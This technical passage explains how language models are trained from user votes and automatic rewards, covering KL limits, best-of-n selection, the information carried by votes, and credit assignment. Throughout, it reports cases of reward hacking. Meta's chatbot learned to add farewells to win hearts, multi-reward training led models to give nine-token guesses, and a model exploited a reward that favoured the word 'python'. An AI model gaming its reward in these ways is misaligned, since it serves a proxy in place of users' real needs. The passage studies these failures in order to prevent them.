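π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.

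The penalty doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and a small change can be enough to produce a bad habit. Raising the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent needs a KL divergence of only about 0.017 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A limit tight enough to prevent that would also prevent almost every useful change.

Best-of-n selection has a KL cost too, even though it involves no explicit penalty. Suppose every answer has a different score, and rank them from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density, taken over the winners, is

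KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

For n = 4, this is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence is about 0.46 nats for n = 4 and never exceeds 0.69, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is very unlikely, as with long replies. Mroueh (2024) derived the same upper limit by a different method in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

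Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n answers beats a single random one at most n / (n + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward used to pick it. That is 80 per cent for n = 4 and 67 per cent for n = 2. By this measure, Nie and colleagues' limit of 65 per cent lets each new version improve on the last by less than picking the better of two answers would.

The figure of 0.64 nats is for one round of selection, and RLUF used many. If a policy learned to imitate its winners perfectly, two rounds of choosing the best of four would be equivalent to choosing the best of 16 original answers, and five rounds to choosing the best of 1,024. The upper limit on the divergence would then be 1.8 nats after two rounds and 5.9 after five. These figures don't describe Meta's chatbot, because real training imitates imperfectly and RLUF had a KL penalty, but they show how quickly divergence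 can grow when mild selection is repeated.

How much movement a reward model can support depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in true quality:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons in the training data, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of quality among answers. When K is the smaller of the two terms, it limits the gain. When the data term is smaller, raising K can't increase the maximum gain and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising K by only about 0.7 nats.

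(Best-of-n selection makes good use of its budget. With K = 0.64 and unlimited data, the most that any method could gain is 1.13σ. Picking the best of four with a perfect reward model gains 1.03σ if quality follows a bell curve.)

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the highest gain that each reward model achieved. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The researchers used a large reward model in place of annotators, and they reweighted or selected existing answers without training a policy. They also used comparisons, so the curve may not apply to hearts, whose errors depend on who votes and when.

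### Adding rewards together or setting limits

RLUF tried several weights to limit over-optimisation and chose one that did little damage. A weighted sum trades one reward against another at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on hearts, a gain of 1 in the heart reward makes up for a loss of 0.43 in helpfulness, however unhelpful the reply already is.

The alternative is to maximise one reward while keeping another quantity within a limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the form used by an earlier method called Safe RLHF:

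maximise E[r] − β · KL, subject to E[c] ≤ τ

Here E is the average over prompts and replies, r is the reward, c is a cost such as harmfulness, and τ is the highest average cost allowed. A common solution is to subtract the cost, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from the reward, and to raise that weight whenever the policy's average cost exceeds the limit. But a limit on the average still permits bad individual replies. For example, pointless farewells in 2 per cent of conversations might hardly affect average helpfulness.

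Recent experiments with automatic rewards show that fixed weights can fail badly. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a model equally weighted rewards for correct answers to maths problems, proper formatting and suitable length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The individual rewards were sound, but formatting and length were easier to learn. When the researchers instead kept shifting weight towards whichever reward was lagging, average accuracy on three sets of problems was 60.7 per cent, compared with 37.5 for fixed weights and 55.9 before training.

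In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) compared weights with other rules. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for solving maths problems and for using fewer than 200 tokens.

| Reward | Problems solved in four attempts | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
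| Constraint with an adjustable weight | 22.2% | 9 |
| Reward only if correct and brief | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

All but the first and last rules led the model to guess an answer in about nine tokens. Even a weight of 0.1 on brevity was enough to cause this, because of how the training method, GRPO, scales rewards. GRPO takes the rewards for several answers to the same problem, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of brevity, and dividing by the spread magnifies that difference to the same size whatever the weight. A weight that works for one model may also fail for another. In a different test, where the extra reward was for negative answers, a weight of 0.1 was harmless for this model but ruinous for one with 1.7 billion parameters.

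The rule that worked gives a reward of 1 for a correct, brief answer, 0.5 for a correct but long one, and 0 for any wrong answer. The stricter rule, which gave long answers no reward, probably failed because a short guess sometimes earned a reward while a careful solution earned none.

Meta suggests a similar condition for RLUF as future work, in which a predicted heart would count only if the reply also had a high helpfulness score. The chatbot could then still be rewarded for saying goodbye to someone who was leaving, but not for saying it in response to gibberish. This condition would be harder to get right than the one in Li and colleagues' experiments, where a program compared each answer with the known solution, because a helpfulness score is itself a prediction learned from annotators' comparisons. Version 12 failed by over-optimising a model of that kind.

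## How much one yes-or-no answer can teach

A reward model uses a small number of votes to score many outputs, but it can't add information that the votes didn't contain. Information theory sets an upper limit on that information, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

A predictable answer teaches less. If users say yes with probability p, a yes carries −log₂ p bits and a no carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average of the two is the entropy of the vote:

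H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

If programmers accept 25 per cent of suggestions, an accept carries 2 bits and a reject about 0.42, for an average of 0.81 bits per suggestion. Users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of messages. A heart therefore carries almost 10 bits, but a message without one carries only 0.0014. The average is 0.011 bits per message, so it takes about 88 messages to collect one bit.

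These figures are upper limits. If users voted by tossing a coin, each vote would have one bit of entropy but contain no information about the output.

### What noise removes

Suppose a user's true verdict flips with probability ε before it reaches the log. Roweis (2006), in *Channel Capacity*, a set of lecture notes, treats this as a message sent over an unreliable line. The information that survives is the entropy of the recorded vote minus the entropy of the flip:

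information = H(observed rate) − H(ε)

For a balanced vote with ε at 20 per cent, this is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Getting a fifth of the votes wrong removes almost three quarters of the information, because the developer doesn't know which votes are wrong. At a true accept rate of 25 per cent, the same noise cuts the information from 0.81 bits to 0.21.

Errors in one direction cost less. If a timeout turns 40 per cent of the yeses in a balanced vote into noes and leaves the noes alone, a fifth of the votes are again wrong, but 0.40 bits survive, since every recorded yes is still genuine. (This assumes that the developer knows the error rates and that they are the same for every output, which timeouts don't guarantee.)

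### How many votes it takes to see a difference

Developers mostly want to know whether one version of a model is better than another, and a single vote is very little evidence of that. If programmers accept 25 per cent of one version's suggestions and 26 per cent of another's, one vote provides about 0.0001 bits of information about which version produced the suggestion.

The usual formula for the number of interactions needed with each version is

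n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one.

| Rates to tell apart | Interactions per version |
|---|---|
| 25% and 26% accepted | about 30,000 |
| The same, with 20% of votes flipped | about 100,000 |
| 25% and 25.1% accepted | about 2.9 million |
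| 0.10% and 0.11% with a heart | about 1.6 million |
| 0.10% and 0.20% with a heart | about 24,000 |

The difference between the rates is squared, so a gap one tenth as large needs about 100 times as much data. Cursor handles hundreds of millions of autocomplete requests a day, so it would collect 60,000 interactions in a few minutes even if only one request in ten led to a visible suggestion. An editor that shows 10,000 suggestions a day would need six days to detect the one-point gap and about 19 months to detect the gap of a tenth of a point.

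Even large companies have trouble detecting changes in rare signals. With a million prompts per version, the minimum in Meta's live test, a developer would miss a true 10 per cent rise in hearts about two times in five. The formula also assumes independent votes, so the developer would need even more prompts if a few heavy users accounted for much of the traffic.

### Noise in the gradient

The same arithmetic applies to training, because each update relies on an average over a batch of votes. In the simplified version of Tab, the model has a single candidate edit, which it shows half the time, and the threshold is 25 per cent. If programmers would accept the edit 26 per cent of the time, the model should show it slightly more often.

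The average gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, but a single opportunity contributes 0.375 if the programmer accepts, −0.125 if they reject, and 0 if the model shows nothing. The standard deviation is about 0.155, or 62 times the average. Averaging over N opportunities divides the standard deviation by √N, so a batch of 1,000 would push the model the wrong way about 30 per cent of the time, and a batch of 10,000 about 5 per cent of the time. If programmers would accept the edit 40 per cent of the time, a batch of 1,000 would be more than enough.

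A real model faces many kinds of situations, and a batch may contain only a few examples of each. Jackson and colleagues say the objective for Cursor's agent, Composer, is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress, even with fresh data. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions. If a run averaged 100,000 tokens, a billion tokens would contain only 10,000 runs to judge.

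### One bit per episode

Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning is starved of information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, derives a limit for policy-gradient training. Call one complete attempt, from prompt to verdict, an episode. The update from an episode is

S · A

where S is ∇ log π for the output and A is the advantage. The model wrote the output itself, so S contains nothing new about what earns a reward. Any such information has to come through A. Processing a signal can't add information to it, so the update can't carry more bits about the reward than A does. With a yes-or-no verdict, that is at most one bit, however long the output or large the model. Researchers write this as O(1) bits per episode.

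In ordinary supervised training, a model learns to predict each token of an example text and gets roughly one bit of information per token. A 1,000-token example can therefore provide about 1,000 times as much information as a yes-or-no verdict on an output of the same length.

If verdicts carry so little, a small change to the model should be able to hold all of it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each:

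W′ = W + γ · B · A

Here γ is a constant, and A and B are narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank (this A is not the advantage). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts almost 17 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192.

In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per attempt, the model could learn at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the whole model has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits, and earlier research suggests that each parameter can store about 2 bits. As Thinking Machines had predicted, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak performance as full training. But in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. A later review, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026),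 describes a similar result for rewards based on human preferences, where an adapted 7-billion-parameter model matched or slightly beat full training.

These results fit the information argument but don't prove it, because even the smallest adapter had far more capacity than it needed. The one-bit limit may also apply only to policy gradients. A method that trained the model to predict what happens after its actions could learn more from each episode.

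In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information models get per unit of computing from predicting text and from reinforcement learning. Predicting text yields about 3 bits per token for most of training. Reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens before a yes-or-no verdict, so they get less than 0.0001 bits per token, and agents on long tasks may write a million tokens first. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than predicting text.

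How often the model succeeds also matters. Suppose a question has one right answer, which the model gives with probability p. Showing it the answer provides −log₂ p bits, while telling it whether its own attempt was right provides H(p) bits on average.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 |
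| 25% | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Verdicts are nearly useless exactly where the model has most to learn.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Yet reinforcement learning works on language models, often with far less data than this argument suggests. The usual explanation is that a few bits can have a large effect if they concern the right goal and the model is already close to it. Ord partly agrees, noting that knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

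*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning separates the features that make an answer correct from the rest. In supervised training, the model learns to copy a whole example answer, and nothing indicates which features made it correct. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, and each is judged good or bad. Features that don't affect success appear about equally often in good and bad answers, so their effects on training cancel out, while the effects of useful features add up.

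It helps if the model already behaves much as users want, because choosing among things it knows takes less information than learning from scratch. Picking one of 1,000 ways of working that a model already knows takes about 10 bits. Teaching it a programming language takes far more, and users' verdicts can't teach it the language if it never writes a working program.

Morris and colleagues tested how small the change could be by compressing LoRA further. They trained a short list of numbers and used fixed random matrices to spread their effect across the model. Reinforcement learning on just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached 83 per cent, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

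The starting point of 76 per cent may be too low, since the paper also quotes a figure of 88.2 per cent for the untrained model. The average over six maths benchmarks shows a clearer gain:

| Trained parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 392 | 54.4% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

An update of 13 numbers captured about two thirds of the gain from full training. On the school problems, the model received about 90,000 verdicts, but the update could hold only 208 bits. Each episode can supply at most one bit, and the model evidently needed far less than that.

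*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained small adapters on just 100 problems to imitate models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The adapters matched the accuracy of those models on two maths benchmarks while changing less than half a per cent of the parameters.

Small updates also limit memorisation. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses Morris and colleagues' compression to derive guarantees about performance on new problems. A 208-bit update has only 2²⁰⁸ possible values, which leaves limited room to fit the training problems by luck. By a simple textbook bound, a model trained this way on 7,500 problems should score at most about 10 percentage points lower on new problems of the same kind than on those 7,500, with 95 per cent confidence. For a model trained on votes, such a guarantee would cover its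 approval rate among similar users, but not the quality of the outputs they approved.

These results depend on the model, and it is unknown how far they extend beyond maths. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had been trained on similar problems. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

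*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes one study that gave a Qwen maths model completely random rewards. The model's score on a benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though random rewards contain no information about maths. Researchers disagree about the cause, and other model families gained little or got worse. A higher score after training therefore does not prove that the model learned from the information in the rewards. One way to check this for user votes is to train a second model on the same votes in shuffled order, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with eBay's star ratings.

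### When the bits concern the wrong goal

The reply assumes that the reward measures the right thing. Even maths and coding rewards are only stand-ins for what developers want, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out, and a user's accept-or-reject vote is a looser stand-in than those.

The reply survives random errors fairly well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a reward that wrongly accepts some bad outputs and wrongly rejects some good ones. The gap in average reward between good and bad outputs shrinks by a factor of

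J = 1 − (share of bad outputs accepted) − (share of good outputs rejected)

If 20 per cent of good answers are rejected and 20 per cent of bad ones are accepted, J, the acceptance rate for good answers minus the rate for bad ones, is 0.6. In a simplified mathematical model of training, such errors slow learning but don't change the final result as long as J is positive. When J is zero, the AI learns nothing, and when J is negative, training makes it worse. Experiments with a small language model writing Python code showed the same reversal at zero.

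With limited data, slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model scored 72.0 per cent on a maths benchmark when trained with rewards flipped for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent when none were flipped. A Llama model collapsed at 30 per cent flipped.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. If 20 per cent of answers are flipped, counting a yes as 1.33 and a no as −0.33 makes the average reward 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates from a small set of examples with known answers and uses them to correct the update. On a programming benchmark, this raised one model's accuracy from 9.0 to 10.5 per cent and another's from 8.55 to 8.68 per cent. The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information. To use it on votes, a developer would first have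 to find out what a sample of users really thought.

Errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models with wrong reference answers and found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, with no safe level. According to the survey, these answers did more harm than random flips because they were mistakes the model itself tended to make. The survey found the worst outcomes where a model could learn to trigger a false yes. In one controlled test, a reward that wrongly favoured the word "python" cut the share of correct answers from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

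User votes also contain errors that follow a pattern. In the earlier timeout example, the logged acceptance rate was 42 per cent for the better suggestion and 47.5 per cent for the worse one. By the sample-size formula, about 1,300 votes on each suggestion would be enough to conclude that the worse one was better.

A large, misleading effect is also much easier to detect than a small, real improvement. It takes about 24,000 messages of each kind to detect a doubling in the share of messages that get a heart, as with farewells on Meta's chatbot, but 1.6 million to detect that a better answer gets 10 per cent more hearts. A training run could therefore have enough data to teach the chatbot to say goodbye but too little to make it more useful.

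## Dividing one verdict among many words and turns

If a programmer rejects a 200-line edit because one line is wrong, giving every token the same negative advantage makes the 199 correct lines less likely too.

### Equal shares

Over many edits, these errors average out. Suppose the model can write each of 200 lines in two ways and picks each way half the time. Both ways work equally well for every line except one, where one of the two is a bug. Programmers reject every edit with the bug and accept 60 per cent of the others, so the baseline is 0.3. Edits with the bug have an advantage of −0.3, and those without it average 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Training therefore favours the correct line. Both versions of a harmless line appear equally often with and without the bug, so their average advantage is zero.

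The drawback is noise. If a separate adjustable number controls each line, as in the simplified version of Tab, an edit pushes the important line towards its correct version by 0.15 on average and pushes each harmless line by about 0.23 in a random direction. Over 100 edits, the average push on a harmless line shrinks to about 0.023. But there are 199 harmless lines, and their combined noise (0.023 × √199) is about 0.32, about twice the useful push. The number of edits has to grow in proportion to the number of lines to keep the combined noise at the same level.

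The same thing happens across turns. Suppose a user asks for a script to clean up sales data. In the first turn, the model asks a useful question about date formats. In the second, it writes a script that deletes valid rows. The user complains, the model repairs the script in the third turn, and the user gives a thumbs-up. All three turns get the same positive advantage, including the one that deleted the rows. (Nie and colleagues describe a similar problem at Meta, where users often didn't vote on a useful question and voted for the final answer instead.)

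More data fixes this only if sessions with the mistake get fewer thumbs-up than sessions without it. If relieved users give a thumbs-up more often after a repair than after a script that worked the first time, the mistake raises the expected reward, and better credit assignment would make the model learn the mistake faster.

### Estimating progress after each turn

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so a simple refinement is to count only later ones. The action at step t then gets

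G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

where r_t is the reward that follows action t and T is the last step. If a user gives a thumbs-up (+1) after the first turn and a thumbs-down (−1) after the third, the first turn gets 0 and the third gets −1. This reduces noise without changing the average gradient. But when the only vote comes at the end, every turn gets the same total. A baseline for the whole session doesn't separate the turns either, because it lowers the credit of all of them equally.

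Separating them requires a value function, V(s), which estimates the future reward from any state s. If the only reward is 1 for a thumbs-up at the end, V(s) is the chance of getting one. Developers usually train a second network, called a critic, to predict it. Each turn's credit can then be the change in the estimate:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

Here are some invented estimates for the sales script:

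| Turn | Chance of a thumbs-up before | Chance after | Credit from the change | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about date formats | 50% | 65% | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Deletes valid rows | 65% | 30% | −0.35 | +0.50 |
| Repairs the script | 30% | 100% (user votes) | +0.70 | +0.50 |

The changes add up to 0.5, the final reward minus the starting estimate. If the critic's estimate after the first turn is 0.2 too high, the question gets 0.2 too much credit and the next turn gets 0.2 too little.

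Generalised advantage estimation, a standard method, lets developers choose how much to rely on the critic:

A_t = δ_t + γλ · A_(t+1)

The discount γ reduces the weight of distant rewards, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, setting λ = 0 gives the credits in the table, while setting λ = 1 gives each turn the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before that turn. With λ = 1, the critic's later errors cancel out, but the turn that deleted the rows gets +0.35. A high λ therefore brings back much of the problem the critic was meant to solve.

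Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, trained a critic with two outputs, one estimating the value before each turn and the other before each token. They combined the resulting advantages like this:

A = A_turn + α · (A_token − average A_token in that turn)

Subtracting the average means the token estimates only move credit around within a turn. Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.4 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. With α = 1, the combined advantages are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which still average 0.4.

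Chen and colleagues tested this on tasks where a program checks for success. Their 7-billion-parameter model completed 95.5 per cent of simulated household tasks, compared with 94.3 per cent for a model trained with a critic that valued only whole turns. On a simulated shopping site, it succeeded 76.0 per cent of the time, compared with 75.2 per cent for the best competing method. Both leads are small, and the reported margins of error come from repeating the test, not the training. Subtracting the average made a larger difference. Without it, a smaller model's success rate on the shopping site fell from 72.8 to 55.0 per cent.

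In these tasks, the critic could learn from the outcome of every attempt, whereas a critic in Google's coding chat would have had about one vote for every 180 turns.

### Splitting up a predicted reward

A developer who already has a reward model can use it to find out which parts of an output raised the score. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, did this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The members here are pieces of text. Write v(S) for the reward model's score when only the pieces in set S are present. Of N pieces, piece i gets

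Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. This is the average amount that the piece adds to the score, taken over every order in which someone could add the pieces.

Suppose an edit consists of a useful function and a wrong line. The function alone scores 4, the wrong line alone scores −1, and the two together score 1. The function adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 3. The wrong line adds −1 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so its credit is −2. The two credits add up to 1, the score of the whole edit.

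Twenty pieces already make about a million sets to score, so Cao and colleagues grouped tokens into phrases or sentences for longer texts and used an approximation that needs far fewer scores. In one film review, the word "moving" got +4.0 and the "sit" in "disturbing to sit through" got −1.8.

| Way of assigning the reward | Film reviews | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 6.86 | 6.93 |
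| Spread evenly over tokens | 7.73 | 6.17 |
| Shapley values | 9.27 | 7.31 |

The numbers are average scores from the reward models used in training. In 56.3 per cent of comparisons, an AI judge also preferred the helpful answers from the model trained with Shapley values to those from the model trained with the reward at the end. Spreading the reward evenly helped on one task and hurt on the other, so where the credit goes matters as well as how often it is given.

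The method needs a reward model that can score incomplete text. Cao and colleagues replaced missing pieces with blanks, but a model trained on complete replies may not score such text reliably. Users vote only on whole edits, so the method divides the reward model's prediction of the vote, including any errors in it. They prove that this division doesn't change which policy is best, so it also can't correct a bad reward. Meta's heart predictor gave high scores to farewells, so Shapley values would probably have given the word "bye" extra credit and helped the habit of saying goodbye spread faster.

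### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Group-relative methods such as GRPO compare several answers to the same prompt, so they need no critic. In GRPO, answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a maths question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1.

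This provides a good baseline but doesn't divide credit within an answer. As *Li²SAO* (2026) points out, every reasoning step and tool call in an attempt still gets the same advantage. If all the answers earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the group teaches nothing. For a yes-or-no reward, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of such silent groups as

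p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the chance of success and G the number of answers. With eight answers, the share is under 1 per cent when p is 50 per cent, and 43 per cent when p is 90 per cent.

A developer can assign credit to individual steps by restarting an attempt partway through. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TREEHCA* with models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. After each turn, they measured how likely the model was to give the known correct answer. When a turn lowered that likelihood, they returned to the point before it, sampled alternatives and continued from one of them, favouring those that raised the likelihood. A program then checked the final answers, and the researchers passed the results back to the earlier turns.

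When an attempt branches, the turn before the branch gets a weighted average of the results. Suppose the original turn halved the likelihood and led to a wrong answer (−1), while the replacement doubled it and led to a right one (+1). The weights are inversely proportional to these factors (0.5 and 2), so they are 0.8 and 0.2. The earlier turn therefore gets 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. The replacement counts for less because the method favoured it, which makes its success weaker evidence of how the model would normally have done from that point.

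On questions that require combining several facts, the method (TreeHCA) raised an 8-billion-parameter model's share of exactly correct answers to 50.25 per cent, compared with 48.62 per cent for the best competing method and 48.03 per cent for GRPO. The standard deviation between training runs was 1.27 points, so the lead over the best competing method is modest. Training took 11 per cent longer than with a similar branching method.

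Live products seldom allow any of this, because a user usually sees only one answer. With G = 1, the formula for silent groups gives p + (1 − p) = 1, so every group is silent. A chatbot can occasionally show two answers side by side, but a code editor can't show a programmer eight versions of every edit to judge. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a remedy for silent groups: the model keeps generating answers until their rewards differ. With users as graders, that would mean interrupting more people. A developer also can't go back to an earlier turn, because the user has already read the bad reply.

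### Substitutes for a second answer

A learned value can replace the group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes one attempt per prompt and uses an improved value model instead, though its tests are coding and maths benchmarks. A wrong value only adds noise when it serves as a baseline, but if the developer uses it to judge individual steps, it gives credit to the wrong ones, as with the overrated question in the sales example.

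Developers can also compare a vote with the average for similar situations. This is safe as long as they define "similar" using only what they knew before the model answered. Suppose users approve 50 per cent of short answers and 30 per cent of long ones, and the developer compares each answer only with others of the same length. Both groups have an average advantage of zero, so the model never learns that short answers do better. Grouping conversations by topic can cause the same error if the model influences the topic.

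The third substitute is a simulated user, typically another language model instructed to play a customer. It can respond to eight answers to the same prompt and can keep giving verdicts indefinitely. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, used simulated customers to test a method called Faca, which assigns credit for the customer's reactions as well as for the final outcome.

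They trained models on airline and shop requests. The outcome was 1 if the company's database (or a similar record) ended in the correct state and 0 if not. After each turn, the simulated customer replied and also produced a hidden label for its reaction. Confirming something or supplying requested information counted as +1, a vague reply as 0, and an objection, a request for clarification or a change of mind as −1. Faca compares each reaction with those at the same point in other conversations from the same starting prompt. Every token in the turn then gets

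A = A_outcome + 0.5 · A_reaction

Over three training runs, an 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate on nine sets of tasks was 40.6 per cent with Faca and 34.7 per cent with the outcome alone. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were 52.7 and 42.5 per cent. The reactions could help even when all the conversations in a group had succeeded or all had failed, which happened in 39 per cent of the smaller model's groups and 31 per cent of the larger one's.

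Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered, using one run of the smaller model for each condition:

| Credit | Average success |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 34.7% |
| Outcome and reactions | 39.4% |
| Reactions moved by one turn | 33.9% |
| Reactions with random signs | 32.7% |
| Reactions with reversed signs | 15.1% |

The gain disappeared when the reactions were random or belonged to a neighbouring turn, so giving different turns different credit doesn't explain it alone. Most of the gain came from telecoms support, where customers try steps on their own phones and report what happened. On one set of telecoms tasks, the larger model's success rate was 83.6 per cent with Faca and 26.3 per cent without it. On one set of shop tasks, the rate was 62.3 per cent with Faca and 69.0 per cent without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions are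 useful when customers can see the effect of what the agent did. Real customers don't attach hidden labels to their replies, so a product would have to infer the labels from the customers' words.

In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an even larger benefit from giving credit for each turn, in emotional conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, the simulator updated two numbers, one for the user's distress and one for their trust. Training used the changes in these numbers to move credit between turns, subtracting the average as Chen and colleagues did. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from −22.4 to 22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100, but reached only −4.9 when the final outcome was the only reward.

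Their study also indicates how much error simulated users introduce. When a different model played the user, the trained model scored 16.6 instead of 22.4. Simulators also favoured their own models. Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 models when it played the user itself, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Human judges ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, while the two simulators ranked it fourth and fifth. Overall, the human rankings still agreed fairly well with those of the simulators, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.70.

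VETTA, TreeHCA and Faca all learned from automatic success checks. Faca also used simulated customers. These experiments don't yet show that the methods work with real users' votes.

### Late and relative feedback

Earlier research did use real people, mostly to train programs in games and robots. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The program learns to predict this feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction, much as later systems train on a reward model. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer solves most of the credit problem by considering an action's long-term effects and responding within moments. The program still has to work out which recent action the trainer meant.

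TAMER divides the credit according to how long people take to respond. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, and a step began a seconds before the keypress and ended b seconds before it, the step gets

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from b to a

In one test, a simulated car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer responded to an action after a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a step ends just as the trainer presses the key, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

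TAMER did not learn from a trainer's silence, because the trainer might have looked away or already been satisfied. RLinf's plugin, by contrast, treats silence as a rejection. In Tetris, programs trained by nine people using TAMER cleared an average of about 66 lines in their third game. Some automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, but didn't test it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants watched the dog walk to a goal three times and rated each step from −50 to 50. In the third walk, every dog took the same mediocre route. Participants whose dog had previously behaved badly gave the first step of that walk an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3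 from those whose dog had already been taking that route and −10.8 from those whose dog had been taking a better one.

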